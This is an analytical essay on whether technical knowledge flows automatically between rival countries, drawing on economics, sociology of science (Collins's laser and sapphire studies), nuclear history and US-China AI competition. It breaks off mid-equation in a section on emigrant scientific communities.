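# Does Technical Knowledge Flow Automatically to Rival Countries?

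## The assumption, its premises and the terms needed to test it

Technology diffusion is the spread of a way of making or doing something from the people who developed it to others, often in other countries. It happens through published research, migration, trade, foreign investment, the study of finished products, and espionage. Economists have mostly treated it as a source of growth, since a country that adopts better foreign methods produces more. Between rival states it is also a security problem, because knowledge that improves industry may also strengthen a rival's military. Governments have tried to slow it for centuries. Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating in the eighteenth century, and the United States now restricts exports of advanced chips to China.

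A common view is that an open country can do little to keep its technical knowledge from rivals. The reasoning is that if it trades with them, publishes its science and admits their students and engineers, they will soon learn whatever it learns. This view now comes up most often in debates over artificial intelligence (AI), a field in which American and Chinese companies compete to build the most capable systems.

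### Strong and weak forms

In its strong form, the assumption is that technical knowledge inevitably flows to a rival, quickly and at almost no cost. In its weak form, the flow is only likely, given time and effort on the rival's part. Unlike the strong form, the weak form allows for a lead of several years, heavy spending by the country that is catching up, and policies that delay the flow.

People switch between the strong and weak forms of the assumption. In a 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, *Who'll win AI race?*, the economist Jason Furman came near the strong form. He called it "almost impossible" to stop knowledge about AI from spilling over, and thought Americans must accept that China will learn what they figure out and copy it. He then added that it would be foolish to expect complete containment, and that the United States might protect a small edge. These later remarks support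 only the weak form, since containment can be incomplete and still work for a year or two. A small edge also matters on Furman's account, because he thinks the second-best system may be no use in cybersecurity and military espionage.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* makes a similar leap. It argues against the idea that the first country to reach very advanced AI would gain a decisive advantage, predicts that competitors "can and will replicate" such systems, and cites the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years, as a precedent. That history is fair evidence against a permanent advantage but poor evidence that knowledge moves quickly or easily. Soviet spies had infiltrated Los Alamos, the wartime weapons laboratory (Fortune, 2024), yet the Soviet Union still needed those four years and a vast industrial effort. Four years would be an enormous lead in AI, where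 Asia Society itself counts the American lead in months.

The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), by an American panel that studied leakage to the Soviet Union, makes a more careful claim. The panel thought that controls could not protect sensitive information in the long term, because the Soviets were determined and information could leak through many parallel channels. This judgement includes both conditions of the weak form, time and effort.

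Even a very short gap between two countries would not show that knowledge flows automatically from one to the other. The capability lag is the time between one side being able to do something and the other side being able to do it; the knowledge lag is the time between one side knowing how and the other side knowing. Most published estimates for AI are of the capability lag. Asia Society puts it at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, while the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a reprint from The Economist, gives three to six. A rival can close such a gap through its own research without learning anything from the leader, so independent discovery would produce the same short lag as leakage. The Economist's article describes much of China's progress as home-grown, though it also cites an estimate by Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft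 in Washington, that the gap could almost double without distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one). The Global Times' *Calling China-US AI competition ‘water-skiing’ is mere self-deception* objects to the picture of a single American source and describes innovation from several centres, though the newspaper is state-run and hardly neutral.

### Openness and economic integration

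Openness is how freely a country lets people, papers and ideas cross its borders. Economic integration is how much a country trades with, invests in and produces jointly with another. The two often go together, so people can easily mistake evidence of trade for evidence that ideas are moving too.

In the early 1980s the United States was fairly open towards the Soviet Union but barely integrated with it. American universities took in Soviet exchange visitors, and neither of the two main sets of export rules was aimed at general scientific communication, according to the National Academies panel. Multinational Monitor's *Time to Trade* (1987) gives the Soviet share of American foreign trade in 1986 as 0.4 percent, and RAND's *U.S.-Soviet Trade in the 1980s* judged trade with the Soviet Union insignificant for every Western country except Finland. The Soviet Union nonetheless acquired a good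 deal of American technology, much of it directly relevant to military systems. The panel reported a strong consensus that universities and open scientific communication had supplied very little of it. Scientists had reason to welcome that finding, and it came from their own academies, but it still weakens the case for blaming openness as such for what the Soviet Union learned.

China in 2026 is close to the reverse case. *The Battle over Knowledge* (2026), a review by Alfaro, Chen and Javorcik of how multinational companies spread knowledge, describes how joint ventures with foreign companies, shared supply chains and foreign research spending sped up China's technological rise. Yet the government now requires selected founders, researchers and executives at AI companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before they travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands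 travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that by September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives. Both stories came from Bloomberg and rest on unnamed sources.

The same Chinese companies publish research papers and release open-weight models, which are AI models whose files anyone may download. So a government can restrict one channel of knowledge and leave another open, for example by keeping its engineers at home but letting them publish their research. Britain tried something comparable at various times between 1780 and 1843, when it sold manufactured goods to the world but struggled to keep its technicians and machines at home, as Jeremy (1977) recounts in *Damming the Flood*.

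### Why others can copy knowledge, and why owners can withhold it

The assumption is appealing partly because knowledge is nonrival, meaning that one person's use of it does not preclude another's. Any number of factories can work from the same disk drive design at once, whereas a factory itself is rival. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) takes the term "rival" from the economics of public finance, along with "excludable", which describes a good whose owner can prevent others from using it.

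Romer wrote output as F(A, X), where A stands for nonrival inputs such as designs and X for rival ones such as buildings and workers. A firm that wants to double its output can build a second factory and hire a second workforce. It has no need to invent the product again, so for any multiple λ:

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

If the firm also doubles its design effort, and the extra effort is productive, output more than doubles: F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X). In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with a $10 million factory and 100 workers. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the storage it produces. If the firm had spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would have produced three times the original amount of storage.

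Suppose the second factory is in a rival country. If the rival has the design, it saves 10,000 hours of engineering, but it still needs the $10 million and the 100 workers, and it has to get the design from somebody. Nonrivalry makes the design cheap to copy, but whether the rival gets the chance to copy it depends on excludability, which Romer treated as a function of both technology and law. For example, either encryption or a statute against copying can make a computer program excludable.

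In practice, knowledge is partly excludable. Firms protect it with patents, secrecy and head starts, but still lose some to imitators and departing employees. When one party benefits from another's research without paying its full cost, economists call the benefit a spillover. Alfaro and colleagues cite evidence that society's returns from research systematically exceed those of the firms that pay for it, which means that spillovers are common and large. They also cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 observation that a buyer often cannot judge what information is worth without seeing it, and by then has at least some of it. They still do not adopt the strong form, and write that diffusion is "neither automatic nor costless".

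### Kinds of knowledge, and the steps to capability

Some knowledge costs more to copy than a design does. Romer contrasted the design of a disk drive, which a photocopier can reproduce for almost nothing, with the ability to add, which is tied to a human body. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. Alfaro and colleagues build on this difference to distinguish three types of knowledge.

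- Codified knowledge is set down in papers, designs, code or equipment, which others can read or inspect. It moves most readily. When it crosses a border inside a machine or a component, a government can also identify and track it.
- Tacit knowledge is know-how that people hold, find hard to write down and pass on mostly by working together. Governments struggle to restrict it without also disrupting the movement of talent on which their own research depends.
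- Organizational knowledge consists of the routines, coordination and supplier ties of a firm or laboratory. An outsider usually has to buy the firm, or at least become its partner, to get at it.

According to research cited in the review, moving knowledge from headquarters to a foreign affiliate is expensive, even though both belong to the same company and want the transfer to succeed. A rival acting against the owner's wishes can hardly expect to obtain the knowledge for less, unless all it needs is a file or a drawing.

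These differences matter because a rival has to go from information to know-how to capability. Information describes what a thing is made of, how it works and what the leader did. Know-how is the skill to carry out that description and fix what goes wrong. Capability is the ability to produce the result reliably and in the quantity required, which takes equipment, materials, money and an organization as well as skill. Countries that wanted British industrial technology met the gap between information and know-how early. They often found that machines and designs were not enough and they needed experienced engineers on the spot, according to *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* in Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industry. The National Academies panel had the same gap in mind when it singled out the know-how that a visitor gains from extended participation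 in a research project.

### The six premises

Set out in full, the argument that an open and integrated country cannot keep technical knowledge from its rivals has six premises.

1. A rival can read what matters. The important knowledge is in papers, patents, code and other documents within its reach.
2. People carry the rest. Students, researchers and engineers take with them what nobody has written down.
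3. Trade and investment carry it too. Suppliers, joint ventures and foreign-owned plants teach local firms.
4. A rival can copy what it can buy. It takes a product apart, or questions an AI model and trains its own on the answers.
5. Secrets soon come out, through leaks, theft or independent discovery. The Task Force on Secrecy, a Pentagon advisory panel of 1970, is a standard authority for this premise.
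6. The receiver can use what it gets. It has absorptive capacity, the ability to recognize, understand and use knowledge that comes from outside.

The first five premises concern channels, and one channel can make up for another. For example, a training method that never appears in print may still reach a rival through an engineer who knows it. If the sixth premise fails, nothing makes up for it. A rival also needs every essential piece of knowledge, so the argument succeeds only if each piece arrives through at least one channel in a form the rival can use. The strong form also requires that channel to be quick, cheap and beyond the leader's power to close.

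Some, including Furman, think that secrets of this kind cannot be kept. Others emphasize how hard knowledge is to transfer. Alfaro and colleagues make this point about tacit and organizational knowledge. Jeremy, in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, found that entrepreneurs around Philadelphia acquired only portions of Britain's textile technology, and that markets, technical constraints and policy all affected what they got and when. A third group thinks the flow depends on policy. In "Lock Down the Labs", part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner criticizes AI companies for measuring their security against that of ordinary technology start-ups.

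People who complain that AI companies are not keeping their secrets are easily mistaken for people who think nobody could. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fortune quoted in 2024, likened the security of American AI laboratories to Swiss cheese, and War on the Rocks (2025) repeated the comparison as a description of the current situation. Andreessen's stated conclusion was that the government must nationalize OpenAI, a remedy that makes little sense unless tighter control would help.

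### What a rival could want from a frontier lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorted a frontier lab's valuable secrets into four groups in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026).

The most valuable are the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. A leading model's file is probably several terabytes, so stealing it is difficult but possible. A thief gets the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it, and can modify the model or build on it. Weights are codified knowledge, but whoever holds them can skip most of the know-how usually needed to turn information into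 capability, provided they have the chips to run the model. By contrast, Toner stressed that distillation cannot take a whole model and only helps a developer shorten or skip parts of its own training process.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished insights and recipes for designing and training AI models. They include model designs, the order of training steps, practical know-how and untested research ideas. Many fit into a few sentences, sometimes one, which a spy could copy from an internal message. Researchers who change employers often take this knowledge with them. One such sentence may save a competent competitor months of failed experiments but be of very little use to anyone else.

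Training datasets contain trillions of words scraped from the internet and elsewhere. They also include examples people wrote for particular tasks, rankings of alternative answers, and text from other models. Distillation matters mainly for training data, because a competitor can use a model's answers to recreate part of the data it was trained on.

In hardware, the most sensitive secrets are the designs of AI chips. Toner thought these were of limited use to a thief without access to leading-edge chip factories, the overwhelming majority of which are run by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Unlike someone who steals model weights, a thief with a complete chip design may still be years away from having the capability.

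Toner's examples of past thefts involve algorithmic secrets, chip technology and training data, but not weights. Her list has no separate heading for organizational knowledge, probably because an intruder cannot copy it from a laboratory's servers.

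## Published research and the know-how that papers leave out

The argument's first premise is that a rival can read what matters. That is enough only if published ideas reach foreign readers soon and those readers can reproduce the work. Economists have studied how ideas travel, mostly by counting citations. Much of the best evidence on whether readers can use what they read comes from sociologists who studied laboratories trying to do so.

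### How far and how fast published ideas travel

Patents cite earlier patents on related inventions, and economists treat each citation as evidence that knowledge passed from one inventor to another. In *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (1993), Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson used citations to test whether inventors in the United States learned more from their neighbors than from people far away. Industries often cluster in one region, so many citations would be local even if neighbors taught each other nothing. The researchers therefore matched each citing patent with a control patent from the same field and about the same date that did not cite the original. The citing patents came from the original's metropolitan area at least twice as often as the controls did, even excluding companies' citations of their own patents.

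Anyone in the world could have read these patents, but people nearby still made more use of them, presumably because they also met the inventors, hired their colleagues or heard about the work sooner.

Citations have dates, so economists can also use them to measure how fast knowledge spreads. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (2006), James Adams, Roger Clemmons and Paula Stephan found that firms in the United States most often cited another firm's scientific papers about three years after publication, and its patents after 4.8 years. Both figures probably overstate how long the knowledge took to spread, because the citing team had to read the earlier work, do its own research and publish the result before its citation appeared. AI researchers usually post papers online before any journal or conference accepts them, so others can read them the day they are posted.

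Citations are also a noisy record of who learned from whom. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty (2000), in *The Meaning of Patent Citations*, asked inventors who had received patents in 1993 about two patents they had cited and, as a placebo, a similar one they had not. The inventors reported significantly more communication with the people whose patents they had cited, so citations contain some information. But about half of all citations did not correspond to any communication the inventors knew of.

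Patent citations are an imperfect measure of knowledge flows, partly because inventors do not choose all of them. Alcácer and Gittelman (2006), in *Patent Citations as a Measure of Knowledge Flows*, found that patent examiners insert two-thirds of the citations on the average patent, and every citation on 40 percent of patents. They warned that studies that combine examiner and inventor citations may be biased or overstate the statistical significance of their results. Nelson (2009) also pointed to research suggesting that patents and their citations do not capture all innovative activity. An engineer can read about a method and build it into a product without citing anyone, and a rival country's weapons laboratory has good reason not to disclose its sources.

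Keller (2002), in *Geographic Localization of International Technology Diffusion*, estimated how far the benefits of research spending spread, using data that covered most of the world's innovative activity between 1970 and 1995. The benefits fell by half over about 1,200 kilometers, roughly the distance from London to Madrid. That rate can't plausibly hold for AI research today, since it would leave less than half of one percent of the benefits over the 9,500 kilometers between San Francisco and Beijing. Keller also found that technology had become considerably more global over the period, and that a shared language helped it spread.

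*The Geography and Channels of Diffusion at the World's Technology Frontier* (Keller 2001) attributes most of the difference in diffusion between pairs of countries to trade, and about 15 percent each to foreign investment and language skills. Together these explained nearly all of the apparent effect of distance. A distant rival that trades heavily with the leader and reads its language should therefore learn much more than its distance would suggest. The importance of trade and investment also suggests that publication alone is not enough to spread technical knowledge.

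### Laboratories that tried to build a laser from papers

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins examined whether scientists could reproduce a device from its published description. The device was the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser built by a Canadian defence laboratory that he called Origin. Many laboratories wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but the electric discharge then tended to break down into arcs. Origin used pulses too short for an arc to build up and sent the discharge across the axis of the laser. The laser first worked in early 1968, and the Canadians kept it classified until they announced it in early 1970. At that time, nobody else had managed to operate such a laser above about half an atmosphere.

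Conditions were good for learning from print. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and most laser laboratories already owned some of it. Anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. It was also easy to tell who had succeeded, because a laser either works or does not. Origin's scientists published papers, spoke at conferences and received visitors from around the world. Collins found no sign of industrial or military secrecy about the design in Britain.

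In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were building one. He located them by asking each laboratory for the names of others, a method that could miss anyone building one alone from the literature. To check, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through research grant applications, and searched for papers that cited the original ones, but he found no such builders.

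Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Scientists at the laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had taken on somebody from it. Of the twelve main transfers of information that Collins mapped, four involved people who moved for a long period. Scientists mostly learned from the literature what had been done and by whom. A member of Origin admitted that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

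Scientists withheld some of this know-how deliberately. Those at several British laboratories saw each other as competitors, and one described answering visitors' questions truthfully without telling them the whole truth, so visitors who did not know what to ask did not learn the rest.

Even the successful builders did not fully understand their own lasers. One told Collins he had four theories of how they worked, all contradicting each other. A scientist from Origin realized that another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people had thought insignificant, and he noticed only because of his previous experience. In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins gave the example of a large capacitor that someone who had seen a working laser would mount close to the top electrode. The circuit diagram was correct but did not show the length of the capacitor's lead, so someone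 working from it would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and the longer lead would stop the laser from working.

Written instructions could even make the job harder. The laboratory that developed one version of the laser described the shape of its electrodes with equations, and gave the impression that they required very precise machining. One laboratory found the machining impossible, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

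Contact did not guarantee success either. Attempts after a first visit often failed, and the builders had to visit or telephone again. Collins added in *Changing Order* (1985) that nobody had succeeded with help from a middleman who had not built the laser himself.

This is strong evidence that reading is not enough, but weaker evidence that tacit knowledge will protect a leader's lead. Within eighteen months of the first news, all seven laboratories had built the laser or were working on it. One of them, together with a French laboratory, had been no more than six months behind Origin with a more advanced version. The literature also improved, and by the time Collins wrote, one article included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American group that set out to follow it still telephoned its authors first, and as a result decided to make the electrodes from a different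 material.

### A Russian measurement that took the West twenty years

Britain and Canada were allies, and British scientists could visit Origin and ask about the laser once the Canadians had declassified it. Collins later studied a transfer between Russia and the West that took far longer. It concerned the quality factor of sapphire, a measure of how long a vibrating crystal keeps ringing. Physicists wanted a material with a very high quality factor for the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University reported values of up to 400 million. Collins (2001) recounted in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million until the summer of 1999, though groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried.

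The experimenters hung a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing and watched the vibration die away. The hard part was hanging it so that almost no energy escaped into the thread. In 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow, without success. The Glasgow group tried 20 different suspensions on a crystal he had left behind, then learned from him that it was not as good as he had said. He came back in 1999 with another crystal, and they got the high value after a week with 90 hours in the laboratory. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

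Collins attributed only part of the delay to missing know-how. Western groups had not been trying for the whole 20 years, and some doubted the Russian results. Others suspected that the crystals were special, perhaps developed for military use, and the Russians did not correct them. A failed attempt to repeat an experiment is hard to interpret when the experimenter does not trust the original claim. The visits convinced the Glasgow physicists that the Russians were right, even before they led to a good measurement.

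Collins used the case to sort what people learn from personal contact into five kinds of knowledge.

- Concealed knowledge is what the experimenters prefer not to reveal, or what a journal has no room to print.
- Mismatched salience arises when two groups pay attention to different details, so that one does not think to mention something and the other does not think to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge is what a person can convey by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel a thing, but not in words or pictures.
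- Unrecognized knowledge is a habit that makes the experiment work, although the person who has it does not realize that it matters.
- Uncognized knowledge resembles a native speaker's grammar, which people use without knowing how. It played no major part in the sapphire case.

Even researchers who stopped withholding details would still leave out habits they haven't noticed. These barriers gradually weaken as a field matures. Scientists learn which details matter and write them down, and manufacturers eventually build the difficult steps into equipment that anyone can operate.

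Even a short announcement can help competent readers, because they learn from it that the thing can be done. A physicist who had built helium-neon lasers told Collins that you could get one to work once you knew it was possible, but that starting one took so much patience that nobody would believe it worked without already knowing.

### Could the world forget how to design nuclear weapons?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from research of this kind that nuclear weapons would, in an important though qualified sense, be uninvented if states stopped designing them and the last designers had no successors to teach. The documents would survive, but anyone who wanted the weapons back would partly have to reinvent them. The argument is about designers who stop work, but it also applies to a rival that has obtained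 the documents and cannot talk to the designers.

Researchers who drew on the history of weapons programs and designers' recollections summarized their work in The Independent. They described how physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project expected the hard part to be making enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

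Britain's program shows that a country with good information can still have a lot of work to do. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, so they had personal experience as well as documents. The government decided in January 1947 to build a bomb and tested one in October 1952, taking longer than the whole Manhattan Project.

Such delays may have causes other than tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Michael Aaron Dennis lists some of what a country needs to build a nuclear weapon: physicists and chemists, enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, and institutions able to manage a large construction project. A shortage of plutonium will delay a program however much its designers know. Governments also classify many of the details, so a later program may struggle for lack of information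 that can be written down but is kept secret.

The Nth Country Experiment, a Livermore project of the 1960s, is harder to reconcile with the claim. The laboratory asked a few young physicists with doctorates, but no access to weapons secrets, to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. Within about three years they had a design that weapons specialists thought credible, which suggests that competent outsiders can work out the physics from published sources, given time. But when the physicists wanted to know how an experiment would turn out, specialists at the laboratory told them, and nobody had to manufacture the weapon. The physicists therefore skipped the engineering work that had surprised the scientists at Los Alamos.

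The missing skills also may not have to come from weapons designers. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asked where aspiring nuclear states find their workforce if they are not recruiting former Soviet weapons scientists. Ordinary training in physics, metallurgy and explosives must supply some of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is persuasive if it means that a rival with documents still has years of work ahead. It doesn't show that the rival will fail, and the word "reinvention" implies that the rival can succeed.

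### What AI companies still publish

AI researchers used to publish a great deal. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and any competitor could build on it. In 2020, OpenAI disclosed the size of its GPT-3 model and the mix of text used to train it. Three years later, in its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the company withheld the new model's size, hardware, amount of computing power, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

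Google has become more cautious too. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made it harder to get work approved for publication. The companies still publish long reports on their models' capabilities and risks. Much like the early papers from Origin, these reports show competitors that something works without explaining how to do it.

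Chinese companies have published more of their methods. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report", from December 2024, describes a model that uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) for each piece of text. It also explains how to reduce the memory the model needs for long texts, and how to train with less precise arithmetic, which takes less computing power. A month later DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model it had trained to work through problems step by step, and a paper on the training. Alibaba has released the weights of many of its Qwen models, but not those of Qwen3-Max, its largest 2025 model.

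American researchers use Chinese open-weight models, which they can freely modify, unlike ChatGPT. In *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, a 2025 opinion article in The Stanford Review, students described a popular Stanford course on reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding its successes. The course allowed only Qwen models for final projects. The students also reported that American papers at ICLR, a leading AI conference, outnumbered Chinese ones five to one in 2021, but that the two were almost level in 2025. The article argues for a policy and relies partly on anonymous sources, so its broader claims about who is ahead deserve some caution.

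DeepSeek's training methods have also spread. In 2024 its researchers introduced group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a scoring program gives each answer i a reward rᵢ. The method then compares that reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes similar answers more likely if Aᵢ is positive, meaning the answer was better than the group's average, and less likely if Aᵢ is negative. Common earlier methods took a lot of memory because they needed a second neural network to estimate how good an answer ought to be. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle adopted the new method for its own open models in 2025.

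The idea that technical knowledge flows automatically to rival countries holds fairly well for Chinese methods that American researchers want to read about. It holds less well for the flow from the United States to China, which is the one that worries Washington, because the leading American companies have stopped publishing many of their best methods. Chinese laboratories can still read older American papers and new ones from universities, but for the rest they have to depend on other channels or their own research.

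### How closely American and Chinese AI researchers work together

In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) measured scientific ties between countries in AI. They took nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 from OpenAlex, an open database, along with 1.2 million other papers that cited them. For each year, they counted how many papers researchers from each pair of countries had written together and how often they had cited each other.

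Such counts are hard to compare, because countries that publish a lot have many links with everybody. In 2021, for instance, French researchers wrote 198 papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians. Yet those 52 made up almost 15 percent of Tunisia's international collaborations, and the 198 only about 5 percent of Italy's. To adjust for size, Gallo and his coauthors generated 500 random networks for each year. On average, every country kept its number of partner countries and its total number of collaborations or citations, but its links were otherwise random. They then calculated a score for each pair of countries:

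z = (w − E[w]) / σ[w]

Here w is the actual number of joint papers or citations, and E[w] and σ[w] are the average and standard deviation across the random networks. A negative score means two countries collaborate or cite each other less than expected from their overall activity.

Between 2000 and 2021, both scores for the United States and China moved further below what the random networks predicted. Two other ways of constructing the comparison gave similar results. The numbers of joint papers and mutual citations still rose throughout the period, but more slowly than expected. Since 2008 the two countries have had more of both than any other pair.

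The raw numbers matter more for the first premise. A Chinese laboratory that wants an American method needs only one good reader, even if Chinese authors as a whole cite fewer American papers than would be expected in a random network. The scores are more useful for understanding collaboration, where people might pick up what the papers leave out. But if the number of joint projects is growing, they may pass on more know-how each year even as that number falls further below what would be expected in a random network.

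Gallo and colleagues added together citations in both directions, so their data cannot show which country was learning from the other. Their comparison also cannot reveal motives, so their interpretation that the two countries are "holding back" on exchange goes beyond the evidence. The data on AI papers end in 2021, before the leading American companies became so secretive and before China's open-weight models drew much attention abroad.

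Knowledge can also travel through third countries. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel grew closer to both the United States and China, while Britain and Germany grew closer to the United States and further from China. India, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan were among those that moved towards China and away from the United States. If an American publishes a method with a colleague in Paris, the colleague's coauthors in Beijing can easily become familiar with it. If Collins was right about middlemen, tacit knowledge is less likely to be passed on this way unless the people in Paris have made the method work themselves.

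### Is AI knowledge already all written down?

Collins's examples involve electrodes, crystals and thread. AI is software, which can be copied without manual skill. One could therefore object that tacit knowledge hardly matters in AI, and that anyone who has the text has everything they need.

The objection is right about finished models. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the results of its developers' skill without learning it. The objection is also right about some methods. Toner told the Senate that many algorithmic secrets fit into a few sentences, and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method fits into one line of algebra. Within days of R1's release, a group at Berkeley reported reproducing the main effect on a small arithmetic game for about $30.

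A small demonstration is far from a competitive model, though. In January 2025 engineers at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, started a project to reconstruct R1 and listed what the release had left out. DeepSeek had not published its training code, so nobody outside the company knew which settings worked best or how they should change for larger models. It also had not explained in detail how it assembled the data for reasoning problems. All of this could have been written down, and DeepSeek had surely written down much of it internally. Outsiders have to experiment to work it out, so it makes little difference to them whether the missing knowledge was tacit or just unpublished.

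Running a large training system takes practical know-how, because equipment fails and people have to decide what to do. When Meta trained its OPT model in 2021 and 2022, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and engineers had to adjust the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, when training became unstable. Meta published the engineers' logbook, which records much experience that usually goes unwritten. By 2024, Meta was training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. It had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, but software handled all but three without significant manual work.

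The change between those two runs looks like the process Collins described, in which people gradually turn a craft into a routine tool. The company's internal software now does what used to depend on its engineers' skill, but a rival would still have to obtain that software or write its own.

There is less evidence that judging which experiments are worth running is a tacit skill. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, and noted that this left out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Readers learned which choices worked, but little about the failures that had led DeepSeek to them or why its researchers had thought certain ideas worth testing. Finding what works might depend on a skill that is hard to write down, or mostly on having enough chips to try everything.

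The Stanford students found evidence of such a skill in the $2.7 billion that Google paid in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. The Stanford Review argued that Google already owned most of his research and was paying for his abilities. That is plausible, but the price is a poor measure of tacit knowledge because the deal also included a license to technology from Shazeer's company, Character.AI, and because hiring a famous researcher keeps him from working for a competitor.

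Tacit knowledge also matters less when the reader is already an expert. Collins found that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on its existing expertise. DeepSeek and Alibaba have trained large models of their own, so their engineers can fill many gaps in an American paper that would stop a newcomer. They will know which details to doubt, and they will have learned some of what the paper leaves out through their own failed training runs.

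## Researchers who move, stay and return

The laser builders Collins studied learned what the papers left out by visiting or hiring people who already knew it. The argument's second premise is that countries learn the same way, so a country that admits a rival's students, researchers and engineers ends up teaching the rival. People do carry know-how across borders, but in both directions, and many who leave their home country never return.

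### Who gains when researchers move

Debates about migration often lump together four groups of people, though different countries gain from each.

- Students who go abroad and stay give the host country their work and whatever they knew when they arrived. Their home country loses people it helped to educate.
- Students and researchers who return give their home country their work and what they learned abroad. The host loses a researcher but keeps the knowledge.
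- Researchers who change employer bring the new one unpublished knowledge of how the old one works. If the two employers are from different countries, knowledge passes between those countries too.
- Emigrants who keep in touch with colleagues at home work for the host, but their home country may hear about new methods from them, sometimes before anyone publishes.

Returning students usually bring older know-how than new employees do. A doctorate takes about five years, and much of what a student learns in that time is general skills and published methods. An engineer hired from a frontier lab may know which of its experiments worked the week before.

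People can also join a foreign employer without crossing a border. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, accounted for this when it counted AI researchers. Its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* says it recorded both the country where each person worked and the country where the employer had its headquarters. Someone at the American office of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, counted as working in the United States for a Chinese organization.

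### The chemists who left Nazi Germany

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities, and many of them moved to the United States. In *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) measured the effect on American chemistry. They compared patents in the émigrés' research fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists, because American chemistry might have grown after 1933 even without the émigrés. Patents by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. The increase lasted into the 1950s, according to NBER's digest of the study, *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

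The chemists who reached America might have worked in fields that were about to grow quickly there anyway. The economists therefore made a second estimate, based on the fields in which dismissed German chemists had worked before 1933. The Nazis dismissed people mainly for their ancestry, which had nothing to do with their fields' prospects in America. This estimate also showed a substantial increase.

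The émigrés had this effect by drawing new researchers into their fields rather than by making established inventors more productive. That fits what Collins found in laboratories.

The study covers only chemistry, from 1920 to 1970, and uses the patent histories of more than 500,000 American inventors. Moser explained in *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says* (2014) that patents protect chemical inventions well, whereas physics research was often classified and so not patented. The estimate therefore leaves out the émigré physicists who worked on the atomic bomb, probably the best-known case of scientists strengthening an enemy of the country they had left.

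In this case the gain went to the country that admitted the foreigners. But most of the émigrés had moved for good, so the study is weaker evidence about students who spend a few years abroad and go home.

### Emigrants who help industry at home

Emigrants can also help the country they left. In *Ethnic Scientific Communities and International Technology Diffusion*, Kerr (2008) looked for this effect in American patents. Patents give inventors' names but not their origins, so he used a database of names to estimate the size of each ethnic research community. An inventor called Wang, for example, would probably count as Chinese. He then used patent citations to confirm that knowledge spread abroad through these communities.

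Kerr then examined whether manufacturers in a foreign country produced more when that country had stronger scientific ties to the United States. In simplified form, the relationship is:

ln Y = a + β ln S

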